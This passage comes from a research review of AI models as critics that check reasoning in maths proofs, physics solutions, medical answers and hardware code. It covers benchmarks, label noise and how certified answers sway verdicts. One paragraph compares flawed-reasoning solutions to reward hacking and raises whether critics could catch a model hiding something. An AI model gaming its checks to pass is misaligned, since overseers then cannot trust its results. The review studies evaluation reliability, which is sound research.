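When judging individual steps, all of these critics erred towards acceptance, especially the weaker ones. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest step-level F1 of any prompted critic, 18.4, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. The pattern changes a little for whole solutions, because a solution counts as flagged if the critic objects to any step. A nine-step proof therefore gives the critic nine chances to catch an error or raise a false alarm. By this measure, GPT-5 missed only 6% of flawed solutions and rejected 14% of sound ones. That 14% is six of only 42 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 28%.

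GPT-5 also flagged far more of the flawed solutions (94%) than it could diagnose (63%). The gap is partly due to prompting, since the last column comes from a separate prompt that asked only for the first wrong step. When the researchers instead took the first error from the step-by-step labels, GPT-5's F1 for finding it rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. The F1 of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker critic, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

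Some of the missed errors were obvious once someone pointed them out. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two polynomials to be identical but showed only that they were equal at a single point, then matched their coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation from one point to all points.

### Grading with and without the official solution

Ospanov and colleagues asked AI critics to grade each solution instead of listing its errors. Their test, published in October 2026, has 48 altered solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each graded from 0 to 7 points. The most common planted error is a logical gap, followed by a misapplied theorem. A few solutions have no error.

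They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave i points where the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen if the two sets of grades were paired at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the difference is squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76. They gave identical grades 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

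No model matched that. The study covers 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Of these, 14 also graded without the official solution and marking scheme. The table shows the average kappa of single gradings for some of the 14.

| Grader | With official solution and marking scheme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 |
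| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Taking the most common of 16 grades helped only slightly. The highest kappa in the study was 0.66 with the reference material and 0.53 without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66 by majority vote with a different prompt. It also reached 0.66 with the researchers' own method, in which the model argues for each possible grade and then spends more effort on the grades that look most promising. That method helped weaker graders more, raising Qwen3.5-27B to 0.57, but it needs an official solution.

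Ten of the 14 models graded better with the reference material and four graded worse. Ospanov and colleagues examined GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B and found that these smaller models often failed to follow the official solution and made things up.

The extra material also seems to affect how lenient a grader is. With it, most models were too generous. On average, GPT-5 gave about one point too many, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 and GPT-4o 3.1. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the DeepSeek models graded too low, in one case by nearly three points. Graders may be more generous with the material because an altered official proof still closely resembles the original, so it looks better to a grader that has both. The critics in Hard2Verify had no reference and still leaned towards acceptance, so whether a grader is too generous or too harsh evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

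Kappa measures error detection only indirectly. A grader may find every planted error and still get a lower kappa by deducting the wrong number of points, and without a marking scheme it has to guess how many points each part of the proof is worth. Some of the drop from 0.66 to 0.53 probably comes from that guessing. The test also covers only six problems, and their official solutions had been public for more than a year.

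### Known errors in research papers

A research paper is much longer than an olympiad solution and usually has no official answer. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built a test called ArxivMathGradingBench from errors that authors had acknowledged in their own papers. They searched mathematics preprints posted between 2023 and 2025 for revision notes in which authors admitted that a lemma, theorem or proposition was flawed, and checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. In one note, the authors write that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect and that they no longer know whether the main result is true.

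They compared two ways of using the same critic. In the first, the critic reads the paper and lists the errors. In the second, a model first rewrites the proof as a series of small modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language, and records which modules rely on which. The critic then checks one module at a time, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. Finally, another call to the model is used to decide which objections are serious and where in the original they apply. The researchers call the rewritten form pseudo-formal because it is laid out like a computer-checkable proof but isn't written in a formal language.

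An olympiad solution shows why this can help. The solver proved that a set could not contain both d and −d. Much later, it used this result as if it proved the stronger claim that all non-zero members of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies only the first statement. In the rewritten proof, the earlier result is listed among the premises of the module that misuses it, and the critic noticed the mismatch.

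With GPT-5.4 mini in May 2026, restructuring raised recall on the research papers and reduced the number of unmatched objections, however many runs the researchers combined. But both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors when the researchers counted every objection from eight runs. Restructuring also helped the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers.

In the same comparison on Hard2Verify, both methods caught around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the restructured version wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When the researchers kept the rewriting but dropped the module-by-module check, the critic still did better than on the original text. Some of the benefit therefore comes from spelling out what each part of the proof assumes.

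When critics are scored on the research papers, they get credit for naming the right lemma even if their reason is wrong. They get no credit for a real error that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their precision figures as lower bounds.

To test the reasons as well, they built a smaller set from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the proofs that AI systems submit. The set has 16 proofs with 24 errors that the referees described in detail. In results from June 2026 or later, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort found 66% of these errors in a single run with restructuring and 54% without, at about the same precision (77% and 76%). The difference is encouraging, but it amounts to only about three errors. Additional runs raised the share found with restructuring to 71% and hardly changed the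 share found without it.

### Medicine, law and an invented language

Experts are harder to bring to agreement on what counts as an error outside mathematics. FindTheFlaws covers several fields, and Recchia and colleagues had to label errors differently in each. For code, test cases confirmed the planted bugs. For graduate-level science questions, experts revised deliberately misleading arguments that GPT-4 had drafted. For medicine, clinicians reviewed errors that GPT-4 had made unprompted on exam questions. The researchers had chosen most of these questions because GPT-4 got them wrong.

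The medical questions were very hard for the clinicians too. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each, with internet access, and individually agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two clinicians had reached the official answer. On the remaining 222, a single clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers but caught only 44% of the flawed ones, and named the agreed error in 34% of the cases tested. In scores from March 2025, nearly all of the critics (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) did better than a single clinician on both tasks.

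The result was reversed for Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. The critics judged individual sentences in arguments about whether a piece of Lojban was grammatical. A human expert got 92% of these judgements right, and all five models scored well below that, probably because they had seen little Lojban in training. The ranking of the models also changed between fields. o3-mini was among the best critics for medicine and code but did poorly on legal arguments, where the Claude models were better at naming errors. A critic's score in mathematics is therefore a weak guide to its score in other subjects.

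Both people and models had trouble with bad arguments for correct conclusions. In one of the code tests, the critic read an explanation of why a program was right or wrong and had to say what was wrong with the explanation. Across all the misleading explanations, a human programmer named the same problem as the reference annotator 60% of the time. When the explanation reached the correct verdict for a faulty reason, agreement fell to 26%. Such low agreement suggests that some of these cases have no single right answer.

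### Harder problems, stronger solvers and stronger critics

Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest example of how the same critic performs as the task gets harder. It correctly identified the first error in 73% of flawed solutions from GSM8K, 28% from Omni-MATH and 1% from Hard2Verify, while its false-alarm rate never exceeded 10%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. In both cases, the harder tests also used solutions from stronger models, so the effects of problem difficulty and solver strength cannot be separated using these figures.

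The three solvers in Hard2Verify worked on the same pool of problems, which partly separates the effect of the solver from the effect of the problems. As critics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, most easily. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were entirely correct.

A stronger critic can make up for much of this, and so can more reasoning. Pandit and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's step-level F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 by switching from low to high reasoning effort. Majority votes over up to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B brought no meaningful gain. Their explanation is that checking a proof is sequential work, so one careful reading helps more than many hurried ones. Barkallah and colleagues did gain recall from extra runs on two of their three tests, but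 they counted an objection from any run rather than taking a majority vote.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Experts miss errors and sometimes mark sound steps as wrong. Suppose that a share a of the solutions labelled flawed are really sound, and a share b of those labelled sound are really flawed. If the critic handles the mislabelled solutions as it does any others, then

measured balanced accuracy = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5).

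If a and b are both 5%, a perfect critic would score 0.95 and a critic with a true score of 0.80 would score 0.77. Label noise pulls every score towards chance and lowers the best critics' scores the most. A difference of a few points between two strong critics may therefore be weak evidence of which is better. Some of a strong critic's apparent false alarms will also point to real errors, as Huang and colleagues found when they reread proofs that were labelled sound but that GPT-5 had rejected.

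The formula fails if critics and annotators miss the same errors, because each missed error then counts as a correct acceptance and the critic looks better than it is. The risk is greater when annotators use language models for help, as they were allowed to in Hard2Verify.

Researchers reduce label noise by removing disputed cases, but this makes the test easier. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have removed some especially hard problems. In the surgical part of FindTheFlaws, reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences, and the researchers excluded those 479 from the scores. Barkallah and colleagues started the First Proof set with 39 proofs, dropped one AI system's error-filled submissions, and then removed any other proof on which the referees disagreed. Only three of the final 16 proofs are correct, too few to estimate how often a critic would reject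 a correct research proof.

Labels can also depend on what the experts expect. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and that clinician matched the official answers more often. The other clinicians' agreement did not change.

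## Do critics check the argument or only the answer?

A critic that has the right answer can reject a wrong solution without reading the working. If it does this on a labelled test, a high score is weak evidence that it can follow an argument. Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are a better test, because comparing answers does not reveal the flaw.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

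In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from a small model that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and sorted them into six types. Some depend on a numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others the error doesn't affect the answer, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the question asks only for |x|. Others contain what the researchers call a miracle step, where the right expression appears after muddled working, with no derivation.

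The model may have produced many of the miracle steps by recalling the answer from memory. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other types of flaw.

Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On a set of 32 problems, this was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual, because Mang and colleagues chose problems that the small model had solved only by faulty reasoning.

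### 237 solutions to hard physics questions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports an experiment that separates checking the answer from checking the reasoning. The researchers selected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that had no images, needed several steps of reasoning and had one checkable answer. They dropped flawed questions, which left 79, and corrected the official answer to 14 of these. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question, in numbered steps.

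Each solution was labeled with whether its final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to make a false claim. A false claim counted even if the solver later corrected it or never used it, but a missing justification did not. For example, if a body falls from height R in the problem but a step in the solution uses 2R, that step is the first error, even if a later mistake determines the answer.

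Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 wrote objections to those labels, and Claude wrote replies. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions both had labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The labels for answers are therefore much more reliable than the labels for steps.

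By the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

### Eight critics without the answer

The researchers first tested eight critics answer-blind. The table gives rates in per cent.

| Critic | All solutions flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 0.525 |
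| Qwen3-32B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 62.0 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0 | 34.3 | 26.4 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 64.8 | 45.7 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3 | 42.6 | 16.3 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2 | 38.9 | 10.1 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7 | 76.9 | 17.8 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0 | 72.6 | 3.9 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek had the highest recall because it flagged nearly every solution. Claude Fable 5 missed about a quarter of the flawed solutions but passed 96.1% of the sound ones. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its score probably understates its ability.

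On average, the critics correctly identified the first error in only 26.1% of flawed solutions. Disputed labels account for some of the failures. The average was 38.2% on 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all indicated the same step, although these errors were probably also the clearest.

Even a critic that isn't given the correct answer may judge a solution largely by its final answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied 15 models and found that critics tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On the hardest problems, 39.1% of their false alarms involved a mistake in the critic's own solution.

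The physics researchers also showed critics one step at a time, with the later steps and the conclusion hidden. Average balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and exact localization from 26.1% to 19.6%. Hiding the conclusion may have contributed to the drop, but the critics also had to give a verdict at every step, which created more chances for a false alarm.

### What a certified answer adds

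Next, the researchers gave the critics the right answer, told them it was known to be correct, and warned them that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. It was 0.712 when the prompt presented the same answer as an unverified proposal.

Almost all the improvement in recall came from solutions with wrong answers. The table gives approximate averages over the eight critics.

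| Solutions | Flagged answer-blind | Flagged with certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 52% | 44% |
| Sound | 35% | 24% |

With the certified answer, critics' recall rose by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, recall fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval, a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0). The fall could be due to chance, but there is no evidence that the certified answer helped critics find these errors.

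Giving critics the certified answer also masked large differences between them. Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of wrong-answer solutions with the answer and Fable 5 caught 98.8%, although Qwen had been close to chance without it. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the certified one would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy, higher than any critic that didn't see the certified answer.

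Critics' accuracy at identifying the first wrong step rose from 26.1% to 37.9%. They also flagged a later step more often, with the rate rising from 20.9% to 34.7% of flawed solutions. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment does not establish this.

In another version, critics judged each solution before seeing the certified answer and could revise their verdict afterward. Of the flawed solutions they had initially passed, they then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of those with right answers. This order gave the best localization in the study, 41.8%.

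The results are least secure for solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. There are only 24 of these, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16. Most of the errors also had little effect: eight were in abandoned attempts or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the result. A critic that passed one of these solutions may have detected the error but treated it as unimportant, despite instructions to report it.

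The argument for the answer depended on only two of the 24 errors. One was in a solution to a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The solver correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but gave a drop in amplitude as the reason, when the actual reason is that the mute adds mass. Critics flagged these two solutions 88% of the time when they weren't shown the certified answer and 56% of the time when they were, but two solutions are too few to support a general claim.

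The researchers see a structural similarity to reward hacking, in which a model gets an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. But none of the solvers was trying to deceive the critic, so the data cannot show how often a critic would catch a model that was hiding something.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports a larger test with planted errors. Three critics accepted 90% to 98% of the unedited solutions, and nearly as many when the researchers damaged the reasoning but left the final answer correct. Two of the critics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, rejected most solutions when the researchers changed only the final answer. When the researchers then carried the wrong value through the rest of the working, acceptance rose to 25% for DeepSeek and 54% for Qwen. These solutions contained more false statements, but their conclusions were now consistent with their working.

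### Changing only the certificate

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To control for this, the physics researchers kept each solution the same and changed only which answer the prompt certified as correct. They left out Kimi K3 because they could not turn down the randomness in its replies.

They first took 82 solutions with wrong answers and certified those answers as correct. They then took 50 sound solutions and, for each one, certified as correct a wrong answer that another solver had given to the same question. The table shows the change in the share of solutions flagged, in percentage points.

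| Critic | Flawed solution: its wrong answer certified, compared with right answer certified | Flawed solution: its wrong answer certified, compared with no answer | Sound solution: wrong answer certified, compared with right answer certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −20 | −18 | +21 |
| Qwen3-32B | −56 | −23 | +46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −74 | −24 | +72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −81 | −59 | +66 |
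| Grok 4.3 | −79 | −27 | +72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72 | −57 | +63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −79 | −64 | +66 |
| Average | −65.9 | −38.9 | +58.0 |

Compared with having no answer, critics were better at detecting errors when given the right answer and worse when given a wrong answer certified as correct.

Even the strongest critics missed most wrong-answer solutions when the prompt certified the wrong answers as correct. Gemini's flag rate fell from 84.1% answer-blind to 26.8%, and Fable 5's fell from 83.3% to 19.2%. DeepSeek's rate changed least, but only because it continued to flag most solutions whatever answer the prompt certified.

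Critics even passed solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a critic had named exactly the wrong step without being given an answer. Critics passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when told the right answer, but in 98 when told that the solution's wrong answer was correct.

When a wrong answer was certified as correct, critics often found fault with the reasoning in sound solutions. Counting each critic's verdict separately, they flagged 199 solutions that they had passed when the right answer was certified. In 82.9% of these cases, they blamed a step in the argument rather than saying only that the conclusion disagreed with the certified answer. A reader of such a critique could not tell that the alleged error came from a mismatch between two answers.

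The main comparisons are much more reliable than the results on the 24 right-answer cases because they depend on whether the final answers were right, which the physicists and models rarely disputed. The researchers also chose the main comparisons before running the test. They decided to examine the 177 located errors and the 199 new flags only after seeing the main results.

### Is it reasonable to trust the certificate?

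A critic that has been told the correct answer has good reason to use it. A solution that reaches a different answer must contain an error, and one that reaches the same answer is less likely to contain one. In this experiment, 45% of all solutions were flawed, but only 16% of those with the right answer. The researchers accept that relying on the given answer is not necessarily irrational, but they object that the resulting score combines skill at checking reasoning with information about the answer. A developer who treats the score as a measure of that skill alone will overestimate the critic, particularly if it will later be used where nobody knows the answer.

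Deferring to the certificate also makes more sense for some critics than for others. The average answer-blind critic had a recall of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 35%. Only 16% of right-answer solutions are flawed, so about one in four of its flags on them would be correct, and dropping those flags would often be reasonable. With Fable 5's rates, about three in four would be correct. Both estimates assume that errors behind right answers are as easy to find as other errors, which may be too generous. Fable 5 therefore had much less reason to defer, yet it dropped most of its flags when the prompt certified a wrong answer as correct.

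To separate checking the argument from checking the answer, the researchers recommend testing critics without showing them the certified answer, and reporting results separately for solutions with right and wrong final answers. They also suggest a quick check, which is to swap the certified answer for a different one and leave the solution unchanged. If the critic's verdict changes, the test is partly measuring how much the critic relies on the certified answer.

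### Faulty answer keys and fuller references

False certificates also occur by accident, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had repeatedly failed. In 86 of them, the question or the official answer was defective. Those 86 make up 43% of the 202 text-only physics questions the researchers started with. They did not audit the questions the model got right.

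One official answer was −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but the correct value was 2 − √2. A critic that trusted the official answer would reject a correct solution. Ansari and colleagues included ambiguous questions in their figure for defective ones. Still, the figure is high enough that a few mistakes may remain among the 79 questions in the certificate experiment, even after the corrections.

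False reference solutions also distort marking. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. With no reference solution, the average of the models' marks was off by 12.7% of the marks available. A correct solution reduced the error to 8.3%, and a false one raised it to 31.6%. However, part of this effect came from the prompt, which told the models to mark strictly against the solution provided. In the certificate experiment, critics followed the false certificate even though the prompt warned them to check the reasoning.

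Models do sometimes overrule a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade answers to simple factual questions strictly against a reference, even when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original reference to 49.8% with the wrong one, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4o seems to have preferred what it already knew. Critics may follow a false certificate more readily on hard physics questions because they have no firm answer of their own, although that would not explain why they abandoned errors they had correctly located.

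Critics that check the actions of AI agents can be misled similarly. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested critics on values that an agent enters when it uses software, such as the ID of a hire car. When the researchers hid the text containing the right value and left a wrong one visible, critics scored the right value higher only 27% to 40% of the time, depending on the critic. The researchers then had a separate model read the full record and write down the expected value without seeing the agent's proposal. With this reference, all four critics separated right values from wrong ones almost perfectly. An independent reference can help critics a lot if it is correct.

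A worked solution can help a critic in ways that a final answer cannot. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme scored poor proofs about 1.7 points too high. Of the 20 proofs whose grades changed most when the grader had this material, 80% were polished but contained fundamental logical errors. The certified answers in the physics experiment included no working, so the critic could use them to spot a wrong conclusion but had no correct argument to compare with the solver's.

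## Controlled tests of false alarms and missed errors

The certificate experiment changed the answer that the prompt certified while keeping each solution the same. Other researchers vary the solution to a given problem. In a paired design, the critic judges a sound version and a flawed version of the same item, usually one at a time. Both versions have the same subject and level of difficulty, so these cannot explain why a critic passes one and flags the other. The design also exposes critics that heavily favor one verdict. A critic that flags everything never judges both versions correctly, whereas one that decides by coin toss does so a quarter of the time.

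The easiest way to make a pair is to plant an error in a sound solution. Researchers can plant different kinds of error to see which ones critics miss, but they learn less about how often critics would catch natural errors. The text around a planted error was written for the correct version and may give the error away, whereas a model that makes its own mistake goes on to write text that fits the mistake.

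A training experiment suggests that the difference between planted and natural errors matters. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on reasoning with planted errors learned to correct such errors but not their own. The planted errors covered the same range as the natural ones, so a missing type of error does not alone explain the failure.

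### Hardware code with simulated proof of every bug

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) builds a paired test from digital circuit code written at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how a circuit moves and changes data at each tick of its clock. Engineers can simulate such a design, but this takes time and needs a set of tests, so a critic that could find bugs by reading the code would be useful.

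The test has 114 pairs of short modules in the language Verilog, each with one correct module and one buggy one. In 97 pairs, a language model made the bug while trying to write the module. In the other 17, engineers inserted it by hand. Each correct module passed its tests in a simulator and each buggy one failed. The critic saw the specification and one of the two modules, had no tools, and replied with a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason.

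The table gives the results for all 12 critics, in per cent.

| Critic | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6 | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 93.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.8 | 14.9 | 84.2 |
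| o4-mini | 2.6 | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

In total, the critics rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so good and bad critics differed mostly in how often they raised false alarms. Jin and Chen's critics of Python code also leaned towards rejection, while critics of olympiad proofs leaned towards acceptance. This may be partly because these modules are short (6 to 134 lines) and come with a specification that the critic can check them against. Most of the correct modules also come from a public benchmark, so some critics may have seen them in training.

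Some false alarms came from requirements that the specification did not contain, such as a particular kind of reset. Others came from objections to legal but newer forms of Verilog, or from mistakes about its rules. For example, one correct module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in 8 bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged the shift with 98% confidence for cutting off the top bits, but Verilog widens the number to 8 bits before shifting it.

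The labels needed checking too. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found six in which the "buggy" module was logically fine and had failed only because of simulator quirks. These six accounted for half the apparent misses. In the remaining pairs, all 12 critics rejected one module labeled correct, with good reason, because it contradicted a table in its own specification.

### Asking for the reason before the verdict

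In the standard prompt, Mahmud told the critic to give its verdict first. In a second prompt, Mahmud told it to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding, and to give its reason before its verdict. The second prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma by 11 to 16 percentage points, but made little difference to critics that already reasoned at length.

The table shows how four weaker critics' error rates (in per cent) changed. The last column gives each critic's sensitivity, d′, calculated from these rates.

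| Critic | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59 → 19 | 2 → 9 | 1.89 → 2.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 → 18 | 3 → 14 | 1.85 → 1.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 → 16 | 4 → 4 | 2.10 → 2.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 → 29 | 26 → 36 | 0.86 → 0.91 |

Only Gemma rejected far fewer correct modules without missing more bugs. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama mostly became more lenient, and with 114 pairs, their small rises in d′ could easily be due to chance. The new prompt is still useful if false alarms make a critic unusable, but a team more worried about missed bugs might prefer the original.

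To find out which part of the new prompt helped, Mahmud tested each part separately on the three critics that had gained most. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the critic to trace the circuit, but still give its verdict first, lowered accuracy by 1 point, although the replies became about three times as long. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13 points.

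The order seems to matter because a critic that gives its verdict first can reach a different conclusion while explaining it. Under the standard prompt, 15 explanations contradicted the verdict above them. For example, Gemma called one module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy. When the critics gave the reason first, they got all 15 of these cases right. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because 93% to 94% of modules got the same verdict all five times.

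### Correct verdicts with false explanations

A critic that rejects most modules will catch most bugs even if its explanations are wrong. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with both versions of the module and the simulator's output, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. A person then checked every explanation that the models marked as false.

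About 94% of the explanations identified the real bug. Of the rest, 50 described a fault that did not exist, and 23 were too vague to identify one. Llama did by far the worst, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining only 41%. These figures are approximate because both judging models were also critics in the test, and each rated explanations from its own model family more favorably.

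One module shows how a score based on verdicts can mislead. Its specification required everything to happen on the rising edge of the clock, but the module reset itself as soon as the reset signal arrived. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected it because of a construct that is legal, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the construct but overlooked the reset, so it approved the module. All three critics missed the bug, but only Gemini lost a point. It was the only bug Gemini missed in the test.

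### Synthetic bugs were easier to catch

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with a synthetic bug, made by changing one operator or value in the correct module. With 12 critics, this gave 504 comparisons between a real and a synthetic bug in the same design. Critics missed the real bug in 28 of these (5.6%) and the synthetic bug in 9 (1.8%). The false-alarm rate hardly changed, as expected, because the correct modules were the same.

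A test with only synthetic bugs would therefore have made these critics look about a third as likely to miss a bug as they were with real ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own bug is part of code it generated to look right. The real bugs in this comparison came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of fairly old models, and bugs from stronger models may be harder to spot. Planted errors may also make critics look more reliable than they are in tests where one model reviews another's work.

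### Critics often overlook what is missing

*Critical or Compliant?* compares three kinds of error planted in ordinary prose, using explanations of moral judgements on 400 scenarios. Each scenario consists of an image and a short text. The researchers either deleted a step that the judgement depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap, rewrote a step so that it contradicted an earlier one, or added a detail that was not in the image or text.

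When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, six models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, depending on the model. Replacing this generic question with a prompt that named the kinds of error to look for considerably improved detection of omissions. Repeating the generic question still left many omissions undetected. In a smaller test with five calls per explanation, the critic caught every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five calls.

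People also had trouble noticing omissions. Each of 800 participants read one explanation, and 39% of those whose explanation had an omission noticed it, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Good explanations leave out many things on purpose, so this is a problem with the test as well as with the readers.

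Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by using clinical notes, which a critic can compare with a transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a fact removed, added or altered. They then tested eight critic designs, all using the same model, which differed in what the critic checked, how it answered and how many times they asked it.

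When the flawed note contained added or altered content, the critics scored it below the error-free version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. When the critic judged one note at a time, telling it to check for completeness as well as accuracy made it flag about 40% of notes with omissions, up from about 10%. But the false-alarm rate also rose, from 9% to 32%, so the instruction mainly made the critic flag more notes, whether or not they were flawed.

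These critics had to answer without extended reasoning, which probably limited their performance. A Gemini model whose reasoning could not be turned off caught about 20% of omissions with one of the designs, at a false-alarm rate below 4%. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

The gap was even wider in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where critics corrected answer keys for word-meaning tasks. They removed 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had planted but restored only 10% to 15% of the entries they had deleted. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, did somewhat better at restoring entries, but only because it proposed many additions that did not belong.

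### Why an absence is harder to notice

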